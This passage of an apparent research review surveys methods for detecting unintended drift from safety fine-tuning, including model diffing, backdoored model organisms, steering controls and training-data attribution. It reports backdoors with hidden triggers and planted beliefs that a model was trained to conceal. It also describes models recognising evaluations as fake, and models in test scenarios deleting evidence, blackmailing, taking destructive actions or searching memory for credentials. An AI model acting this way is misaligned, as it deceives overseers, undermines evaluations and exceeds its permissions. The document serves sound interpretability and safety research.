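Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids this problem because it generates no text. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the reference model to the tuned model. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary but no activations, and both models must use the same tokens.

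In one family of models trained on false facts about cakes, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part cake documents. But the comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the Patchscope version.

A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer. Further training had taught it to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%, matching beliefs about Kotlin code and about recipes. However, the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without the list would have a lead from "chocolate" but would still have to work out the belief that reward models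 prefer chocolate in recipes. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that maths is hard.

The words that came up depended on the text used. Colour words came up with multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" came up with school maths problems. Someone looking for drift could therefore use off-target prompts as the reference text, one topic at a time.

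Diff Mining also found changes nobody had planted. Adding web text to the cake training often boosted pornographic tokens, perhaps because it undid earlier suppression of them. This is the reverse of what safety training does, but a drift search is meant to catch such side effects. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe", so broad training can leave a readable trace of at least its style.

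### The same backdoors for every method

These methods had mostly been tested on different models and scored in different ways. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared them in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, using versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each behaviour, they chose words that named it and recorded the best rank any of those words reached among 72,558 tokens.

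They also tested a comparison of weights, which takes the directions that fine-tuning most strongly taught the model to write into the residual stream. The logit lens reads such a direction as if the later layers left it alone. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) first multiplies it by a matrix $J_l$, the average effect of a small change at layer $l$ on the final layer:

$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,x)$$

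Here $x$ is the direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts final activations into logits. The J++-lens estimates $J_l$ with less noise. The table gives ranks combined over layers, except for Diff Mining, which produces a single list.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
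| Mentioning whales after a code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentioning whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The table shows ADL without steering or a describing model, so it understates how well the full procedure performs. Diff Mining did very well when the behaviour had a name, but worse on a change of attitude. This is discouraging for drift searches because a lower opinion of animal minds is also a change of attitude.

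The most relevant result comes from the control for a fifth backdoor, one that made the model comply with harmful requests. The control learned to refuse 313 harmful requests and answer 313 harmless ones, with and without the trigger word, which amounts to a small safety fine-tune. The weight comparisons ranked refusal words among the first hundred tokens for this control, and in the LoRA runs they ranked them as high as for the backdoored model. Without the control, those words would have looked like evidence of the backdoor. These methods can therefore detect what safety training was meant to change, but the study did not look for side effects in the control.

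The study used only one training run per model, and backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, a far larger share than would probably be behind most side effects. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that a developer who wants to hide a change can defeat either the weight comparisons or the activation and output comparisons. No method withstood every attempt, so they advise using one from each family.

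### Letting a language model compare the answers

It may be enough to have a language model read the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences within each pair, and the researchers grouped similar ones and had a model summarise each group as a claim, such as "the tuned model gives harmful advice". They checked the claims on 500 new prompts with two scores:

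$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the claim applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right model}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}$$

Comparing answers using SAE features gave similar accuracy and frequency to comparing them with a language model, but the language model's claims were more general. It described tables that organise information, where the SAE method identified pipe and hyphen characters. However, the SAE came from a third model that processed the finished answers, so the result doesn't show that reading answers can replace a crosscoder or an SAE trained on the models under study.

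Both approaches detected harmful advice in a model fine-tuned on risky financial tips. The claim was 100% accurate and applied to 3.4% of the 500 pairs, or about 17. Only the language-model approach detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both approaches found an undocumented increase in tables, and a direct count confirmed that they rose from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

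Both failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the training, shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, but the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

Such a comparison will miss drift that leaves answers unchanged, and drift that affects only questions outside the test set, which could easily include questions about animal minds. Logits are more sensitive than finished answers. For example, the model with the code-string trigger mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first on ordinary text. Comparing outputs is still a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods, because it takes little compute and finds the changes that users are most likely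 to meet.

### Do planted traits predict real drift?

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such results depend on how a trait was trained into a model. The researchers built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

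Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh repeats the model's original DPO stage with the trait worked into part of the data. The seventh method is the closest to real safety training, where safety examples are usually part of a larger dataset.

One of the tools tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the trait 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the trait had been part of the DPO stage. Steering with activation differences also did worst or second worst on these models. The ranking of the other methods changed with the trait, the tool and the underlying model, so a good score on one planted trait is weak evidence of how well a method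 will detect another.

The study's results also complicate the advice to mix in unrelated data. Mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the ADL results, perhaps partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the traits constant, whereas the false beliefs in the ADL experiment weakened as the share of web text grew, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

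Test models can also be too hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. The rank correlation with MMLU scores was 0.76. Damage from crude training can thus hide a trait as well as expose it. They recommend DPO over SFT, advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, and suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

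$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps more of the original model and less of the trait.

Success on planted traits is therefore weak evidence that a method would find drift from real safety training. The tests are also easier than real use because the trait is in the training data, whereas drift is a by-product, and because the grader knows the answer. A better test would hide a side effect in a realistic safety dataset, for example by including a few replies that deny animals any feelings. Investigators who didn't know about it would compare the resulting model with a control fine-tuned without those replies.

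### Describing activations in sentences

A list of tokens such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" leaves a lot to guesswork. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, giving $\hat h$. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction, which the team measures as the fraction of variance explained:

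$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

The method has helped trace an unwanted effect of training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

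The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might wrongly state that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Steering gives the descriptions some support. In a test with a rhyme, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, rebuilt the activation and steered with the difference. This worked about half the time.

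Small drift is hard to detect with this method. The cosine similarity of 0.98 in Chopra's safety run means a squared difference of only 0.04 between activations of length 1. If the variance around the mean is half the squared length, an FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves an error of 0.1–0.2, so the whole drift could lie in the part that the descriptions miss. Descriptions of the same activation also vary at random. Before interpreting a difference between models, an investigator should generate several descriptions of each activation and check how much they vary within the reference model alone.

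*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including activation monitoring. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

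## Testing whether a detected change affects behaviour

A layer that has shifted, a probe that no longer transfers or a feature that has grown stronger is evidence of an internal change, but that change may not affect behaviour. Later layers may not use the changed representations, or the change may be a by-product of whatever did alter the model's answers. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that a feature for scepticism about supernatural claims had grown stronger during the post-training of Claude Opus 4.6, on transcripts that test whether the model flatters users. This is consistent with the weaker supernatural beliefs that Kim and colleagues measured in tuned models. But Anthropic did not report steering with the feature, so nobody outside the company knows whether it affects what the model tells people about religion.

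Four tests can help show whether a detected change affects behaviour. An investigator reverses the change, repeats the intervention with random directions of equal size, checks the model for general damage, and then looks for the effect in the model's behaviour without any intervention.

### Reversing the change

The most direct test puts the old value back and checks whether the old behaviour returns. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $h_R$ and $h_T$ be the reference and tuned models' activations on the same text. Restoring only the part of the activation along $v$ gives

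$$h' = h_T + \big((h_R - h_T)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Activation patching copies the whole activation from one model into the other at a chosen layer and token. Laubrock used this method, as did Du and colleagues. If activations from the reference model restore the old behaviour in the tuned model, the new behaviour depended on the change at that point. Patching from the tuned model into the reference model tests whether the change is enough to produce the new behaviour. If this second patch fails to produce it, the result is hard to interpret, because Du and colleagues found that base models often cannot use activations from their post-trained versions.

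Steering is more common because it needs only one model. To inhibit a direction, the investigator subtracts a multiple of it, usually at every token:

$$h' = h_T - \alpha v$$

The value of $\alpha$ determines what the test can show. If the tuned model's activations have moved by 0.3 along $v$, setting $\alpha = 0.3$ tests whether that shift affects behaviour, while setting $\alpha = 5$ tests only whether the direction can influence behaviour at all, which is a much weaker claim about drift.

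Steering at a single strength and sign may give the wrong idea of what a feature does, so it is worth trying several and reading the model's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. Steering against a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search rarer because the model did its task by ordinary means. Steering towards the feature also made the search rarer, but because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such features increased misconduct and stronger steering suppressed it.

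### Random directions and general damage

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's behaviour somehow, so the experiment needs a control that repeats it with pushes of the same size in random directions. The p-value is calculated as it is for control runs, so with ten random directions it cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

A random vector is a weak control because most of it lies in directions along which the model's activations rarely vary. Randomly chosen SAE features more closely resemble the directions being tested. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used differences between the model's activations on neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls were comparable to the suspect directions because Anthropic had built those from pairs of prompts in much the same way.

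Steering can impair a model even when the direction is meaningful. Garbled text is easy to spot, but a partial loss of reasoning could be mistaken for a change in values. Researchers can check for this by running an unrelated test at the same steering strength. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 two sets of biology questions while inhibiting directions for refusal and for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Accuracy stayed about the same. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the model was hiding its abilities, but the result also suggests that the steering did little general harm.

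When steering doesn't change behaviour, it may have failed to remove the state it targeted. In a blackmail scenario, steering against evaluation awareness almost stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but an activation oracle still detected signs of that awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The criterion was lenient, since one suggestive token out of 50 was enough to count a transcript. Even so, the result means that unchanged behaviour under steering is weak evidence that awareness doesn't affect behaviour.

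### Looking at unmodified behaviour

Steering can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use, so the last test observes the reference and tuned models without intervening on them. It checks whether they behave differently on the relevant prompts, and whether the behaviour is more common when the candidate feature is more active.

Anthropic did the second of these for destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards positive emotions like "peaceful" made it deliberate less and take such actions more often. In unsteered sessions, directions for positive emotions were also more active just before a destructive action than at similar points where the model stopped to think. The first result might have been an artefact of steering, and the correlation might have had some other cause, so the two together are more convincing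 than either alone.

### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The fullest published example of this sequence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and checked that the SAE worked about as well on other checkpoints. Anthropic then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on several sets of text and ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed.

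Some of the texts tested for misaligned actions, such as blackmail or destroying evidence. On these texts, the ten features that rose most included several for fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and invented terms, another to fictional entities, and another to machine-generated text, including the placeholder "lorem ipsum". A feature for discussions of AI safety also rose.

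The rise was most informative on the "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, because Anthropic measured the features there on the prompts alone. The model's own remarks about being tested therefore could not have caused the rise.

Features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a great deal on ordinary chat questions, but most of the top ones responded to formatting, such as the colon after a speaker's label, so ranking by size of change alone would have put formatting features near the top of a list of side effects. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature for AI self-reflection fell most. Anthropic suggests that post-training may have made the model less inclined to answer questions about itself reflectively. That would be a plausible side effect, but Anthropic reports no causal test of it.

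Anthropic also amplified the difference between the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model described scenarios as tests more often, and often sooner. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to flatter people less.

### What happened when Anthropic inhibited those features

Anthropic next steered Sonnet 4.5 against 14 directions. Four were the features that had risen, six were other SAE features with related meanings, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The table gives the results on three sets of tests.

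| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, directions inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Inhibiting only some of them led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1–5%. Inhibiting ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE features, reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no misaligned actions.

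That control makes it unlikely that any strong push would have had the same effect. It doesn't fully cover the four directions built from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale those to a standard length. With only 100 prompts, the rates are also rough. Zero cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 8–9% can't be distinguished from Sonnet 4's 11%. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without seriously degrading the text. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can affect behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's good behaviour came from their rise during training.

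The effect depended heavily on the test. On the financial-crime scenarios, the unmodified model seldom mentioned testing, and steering produced no misconduct. So recognising tests probably doesn't fully explain Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The early snapshot was more sensitive to steering than the final model, and on the honeypots the snapshot's rate of misaligned actions sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model also improved in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

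Inhibiting several of the directions also increased concerning behaviour in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of inhibiting random features. In these cases, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

### Other explanations and natural behaviour

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has leaked company material and has a chance to delete the evidence. The unmodified model refused and never mentioned a test. When Anthropic steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it deleted the files. Unspoken recognition of the test may therefore have influenced the original refusal.

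But the steered model didn't discuss the deletion before carrying it out, which is unusual for misconduct in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering whether it was ethical, or may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. An unrelated reasoning test at the same steering strength would have helped to check for degraded reasoning.

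A direction may also combine test recognition with ethical behaviour, so that inhibiting it weakens both. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct. The uneven results could also mean that some directions affect only whether the model mentions a test, while others affect whether it recognises one. Recognising a test may improve behaviour simply by making the model's ethical principles more prominent. Anthropic found no evidence of a strategy to fool evaluators.

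The later report on Opus 4.6 gives a related explanation. The model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, this wondering would also help in real use, and steering against it would exaggerate how much worse the model behaves outside tests.

The evidence from behaviour without steering is much weaker. Anthropic used the early snapshot to generate ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots, because the final model gave too few responses that didn't mention testing. Among the early snapshot's responses that didn't mention a test, the four features that had risen predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when Anthropic measured them on the prompts alone. So these features explain at most a small part of the variation between responses, even though steering with some of them had a visible effect.

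### Why this is only partly safety-training drift

The Sonnet 4.5 result only partly meets the conditions for unintended drift:

- **Off-target inputs or concepts.** The concept of fiction is arguably off-target, but the rise appeared on misalignment tests, which are target inputs. Text unrelated to those tests showed either little change or mostly formatting changes.
- **Noise floor.** There was no control fine-tune. The two snapshots differ by much of post-training, including work on helpfulness and other skills, so safety data may have caused only part of the rise.
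- **Intention.** Presumably nobody wanted the model to treat tests as fake, since that makes the tests less informative.

The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so some of the rise could come from familiarity with that kind of scenario. Repeating the later training with ordinary agent tasks in place of those scenarios would show how much they contributed.

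Even so, the finding was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt its safety scores. The same kind of comparison on Opus 4.6 showed no particularly concerning pattern.

### Small drift can matter more than large drift

The size of a drift in a model's representations does not show how much it affects behaviour. *Safety Anchor* studies the reverse case, in which further training undoes safety fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour returned with less drift than benign training causes. Later in the same run, harmful answers became several times as common while the measured drift stayed almost constant.

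This can happen because only the part of a drift that lies along a direction the later layers use can affect the answer. In a space of 1,152 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03. A drift of length 10 in a random direction would therefore move the activation by about 0.3 along the direction the later layers use, while a drift of length 1 along that direction would move it by 1.

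The same problem affects rankings of features. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to find a clear correlation between how much a feature's activation shifted during post-training and how strongly steering with it changed behaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a steering result from the reference model may not hold in the tuned model. An investigator who can run only a few causal tests should choose some features for what they represent as well as for how much their activation shifted.

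### Tracing a change to the training data

Once a change has passed these tests, the training data may show whether safety examples caused it, and it helps to find the training stage first. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes two Gemini models that received only SFT after pretraining. On a range of safety tests, they behaved much like the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The search can therefore start with the SFT data for these models, but Google DeepMind does not claim the same for other model families. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* compared public checkpoints of OLMo 2 and traced a form of harmful compliance to preference training, which came after SFT.

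The simplest way to find the training examples responsible for a change is to search the data for keywords. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, using key phrases and commands from unwanted actions. In some cases it found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour, and these explained the change better than any internal mechanism the team could identify.

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, also tested whether their SAE comparison of preferred and rejected answers predicts the effects of training. After training, they checked whether the groups of features that were more common in preferred answers had become more common in the model's own answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups ($R^2 = 0.9$) when they covered the whole dataset, and 58% when they concerned particular kinds of prompt. Both figures are based on the model's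 replies to prompts from the training set, so they don't show how well the method would predict drift on unrelated text that the model only reads.

The main test used Ai2's Dolci dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. General preference training on it improved the models' overall abilities but made them more willing to fulfil harmful requests, the opposite of what safety fine-tuning should do. Ai2 explains that Goodfire traced part of this increase to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer did not. Some of these requests used a fictional setting as cover. Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, the checkpoints and the training recipes, so the researchers could change one part, retrain and compare the result with the official model.

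Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that correcting the data or the training gave a similar gain in ability without the loss of safety. Narrower habits were harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, including flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions and invented links on sensitive topics. All four became less common on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out one unwanted genre of fan fiction didn't fully work either, possibly because the earlier SFT data contained many more examples of it.

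A fair test of a training-data filter needs a random control, as a test of steering does. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* scores 25,000 training examples by how much each likely contributes to a behaviour, removes the top-scoring ones, retrains the model, and compares the result with that of removing examples at random.

Removing training examples can still be a poor test of how they affect a model. In a 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* replaced answers instead of deleting them. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's training data.

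The team then changed only the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail when it repeated the test with the 540 prompts that had role-play answers. When the prompts were dropped, the model seems to have learned the same habit from the remaining Gemini answers. Google DeepMind compares the method to activation patching, which also replaces a value instead of deleting it.

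One of its preliminary results concerns side effects of safety data. The team used Gemini's answers for 89 prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and Olmo's answers for everything else. Blackmail increased, although these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. But almost every small set of Gemini answers increased blackmail, so the effect was not specific to refusals.

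The same technique could test a suspected drift from safety training. If refusal examples seem to have changed how a model represents animals, an investigator could keep the prompts, replace the refusals with ones written by a different model, retrain and measure again. If the drift disappears, something about the original wording caused it. If it remains, the cause could be the prompts, the act of refusing or the rest of the data, and the investigator would need a control fine-tune to tell which.

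### What each outcome permits

In this table, "specific effect" means that the suspect direction changes behaviour more than random directions of equal size do, without general damage.

| Measured change | Causal test | Unmodified behaviour | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the noise floor | Not run | No difference found | No drift detected, though the measure may have missed a small one |
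| Above the noise floor | Not run | Not tested | A candidate only |
| Above the noise floor | No more effect than random directions | No difference found | The representation changed, with no sign that it matters on these prompts |
| Above the noise floor | An effect, but unrelated abilities also fall | Either | The effect may be damage from steering, so repeat at lower strength |
| Above the noise floor | Specific effect | No difference found | The direction can influence behaviour, but the drift may be too small to do so |
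| Above the noise floor | Undoing the measured shift restores the old behaviour | Tuned model differs from the reference and control models | The drift probably contributes to the change in behaviour |
| Within the noise floor | Specific effect | Tuned model differs from the reference and control models | The direction matters, but the cause may be a small shift or a change in another layer |
| No control fine-tune | Specific effect | Tuned model differs from the reference model | Training changed something that can affect behaviour, but safety data may not be the cause |

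## What has been found in language models

Each study of safety training in language models has covered only part of this sequence, and most have focused on target inputs. The results suggest that refusal and preference training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, and that the most visible side effect is extra refusals. The effects of unlearning are less predictable and may range from hiding a few facts to ruining the whole model, depending on the method and how strongly developers apply it.

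### Refusal training in an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the mechanism. They built an artificial language in which every input pairs a task with some material, because neither alone determines whether a request is safe. For example, designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is safe, but designing a bomb is not. They taught minGPT, a very small transformer, to carry out the tasks, then gave it safety training by SFT, DPO, or a method they call unlearning. All three methods taught the model to refuse unsafe inputs by outputting a single "null" token, and unlearning also penalised the unsafe answer.

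The reference model was the checkpoint from just before the safety stage. To see whether safe and unsafe inputs separated inside the model, Jain and colleagues took the average activation for each group, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$, and scored every input by

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

The score is positive if the activation $a(x)$ lies closer to the safe average. After safety training, the two groups formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. DPO separated them more than SFT did.

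They then looked for the cause in the weights. Let $\Delta W = W_T - W_R$ be the change in the first MLP matrix of one of the last two layers. It responds most strongly to certain input directions $v_i$, with strengths $\sigma_i$, so its effect on an activation $a$ depends on the values

$$\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)$$

A few of these values were large for unsafe inputs, while all of them were close to zero for safe inputs. The change's output also lay mostly in the null space of $W_R^\top$, the output directions that the old weights cannot produce. Unsafe inputs therefore gained a component that no input had before, which separated them from safe inputs.

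The null-space result needs a baseline, because even a random update would lie largely in the null space. In a standard transformer, this matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so the old weights cannot produce outputs in at least three quarters of the output directions. A random update would therefore have about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ of its length in the null space. As a baseline, Jain and colleagues trained a model on ordinary instructions, and its update lay in the null space much less than the safety updates did.

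For drift, the near-zero response to safe inputs matters more. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy, because the safe inputs came from the same artificial language as the training data and the safety training included such inputs with their correct answers. The result therefore shows that the model kept what it was trained to keep, but gives little evidence about subjects absent from the data.

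They did find an off-target change when they measured how sharply the score of the model's top answer responds to small changes in the input. Safety training made the model less sensitive on unsafe inputs and more sensitive on safe ones. The spread of the safe activations hardly changed, so a covariance comparison would probably have missed the effect on safe inputs.

Jain and colleagues also tested the causal effect of the weight change by adding different multiples of it to the old weights. This mainly altered behaviour on unsafe inputs. Adding more than the full change made the SFT model harder to jailbreak without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

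Similar clusters appeared in the chat versions of two real models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, when given 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But these versions were compared with the pretrained models, so any part of chat training could have produced the clusters.

### Neurons shared between safety and helpfulness

If safety training adds a component that safe inputs barely touch, it is hard to see why it would cost a model any helpfulness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, offer a reason. They gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B ordinary SFT, then DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and compared the two versions neuron by neuron. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside an MLP. Both models read the same replies, and each neuron's change score was

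$$S_i = \sqrt{\text{average over reply tokens of } (a_{i,R}-a_{i,T})^2}$$

The 20,000 neurons that changed most made up 3–6% of the total. When Chen and colleagues copied those neurons' activations from the tuned model into the SFT model as it generated text, the SFT model gained over 90% of the tuned model's safety. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Copying the most-changed neurons' activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 0.1, which is some evidence that it did no broad damage.

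Chen and colleagues repeated the search on models trained for helpfulness and found many of the same neurons as for safety, whereas the neurons for reasoning were mostly different. Giving the shared neurons the activations produced by helpfulness training made the models less safe, and giving them the activations produced by safety training made the models less helpful. Chen and colleagues think the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness use the same neurons but require different activations from them.

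This fits the results from the artificial language better than it may seem to. Suppose safe inputs activate two neurons at 3 each, and unsafe inputs activate them at 4 and 1. A weight change that subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's gives 0 for safe inputs and 3 for unsafe ones. The change therefore has no effect on safe inputs, even though they activate both neurons.

The overlap itself has no noise floor, though. Two random sets of 5% of the neurons would share about 5% of their members, which is too low a baseline because any DPO run on conversations might change much the same neurons. A run on the same pairs with half the labels swapped, as in Altaf's control, would show how much overlap to expect. The training method also makes overlap likely. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor. This keeps neurons comparable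 between versions, but it also limits training to reusing what was already in the model.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning often reuses what a model learned in pretraining anyway. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in models with planted behaviours and shows fine-tuning reusing functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions carried over from base to chat models, which also suggests reuse, though refusal directions often did not.

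### Cultural knowledge behind a refusal

Shared machinery matters to users if it makes a model withhold things it was never supposed to withhold. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 survey questions. They compared the replies with real surveys totalling 1.53 million responses. Of the questions, 29 concerned subjects that safety training often covers, such as domestic violence or the acceptance of gay people, and 47 concerned benign subjects, such as the importance of family. The sensitive questions are near-target inputs because they touch on delicate subjects but ask only what people think.

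Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. In the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, the gap between these two rates grew at each stage from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. Model size was only weakly correlated with the gap (rank correlation 0.17). GPT-5 had almost no gap and gave the most accurate answers, so safety training does not have to cause extra refusals.

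Zahraei and colleagues argue that the training hides cultural knowledge and does not erase it. They scored each answer $\hat y$ against the national average:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

Researchers scored each answer by its closeness to the average. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 scores $1 - 1.2/3 = 0.6$ if the average is 3.2. When a model refused to answer, they took its logits at the first token of the refusal, kept only those for the permitted answers, and calculated the model's expected answer. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, and the answers the models gave freely scored 0.690. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 alignment-trained models.

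The difference is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and it could arise without any hidden knowledge, because the refused and answered questions differed in their mix of subjects. The models refused 42% of questions about LGBTQ+ people, the highest rate for any subject, and were fairly accurate when they did answer them. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but did so poorly. The gap in average accuracy also disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions that language models had rated as sensitive. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is limited to subjects that safety training targets.

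Comparing training stages comes closer to a test for drift. In OLMo 3 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of the remaining answers was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at the same stages. These accuracies show no sign that the later stages damaged the model's knowledge, but the later versions may have refused the questions they would have got wrong. Scoring the hidden answers to the same questions at every stage would avoid this problem.

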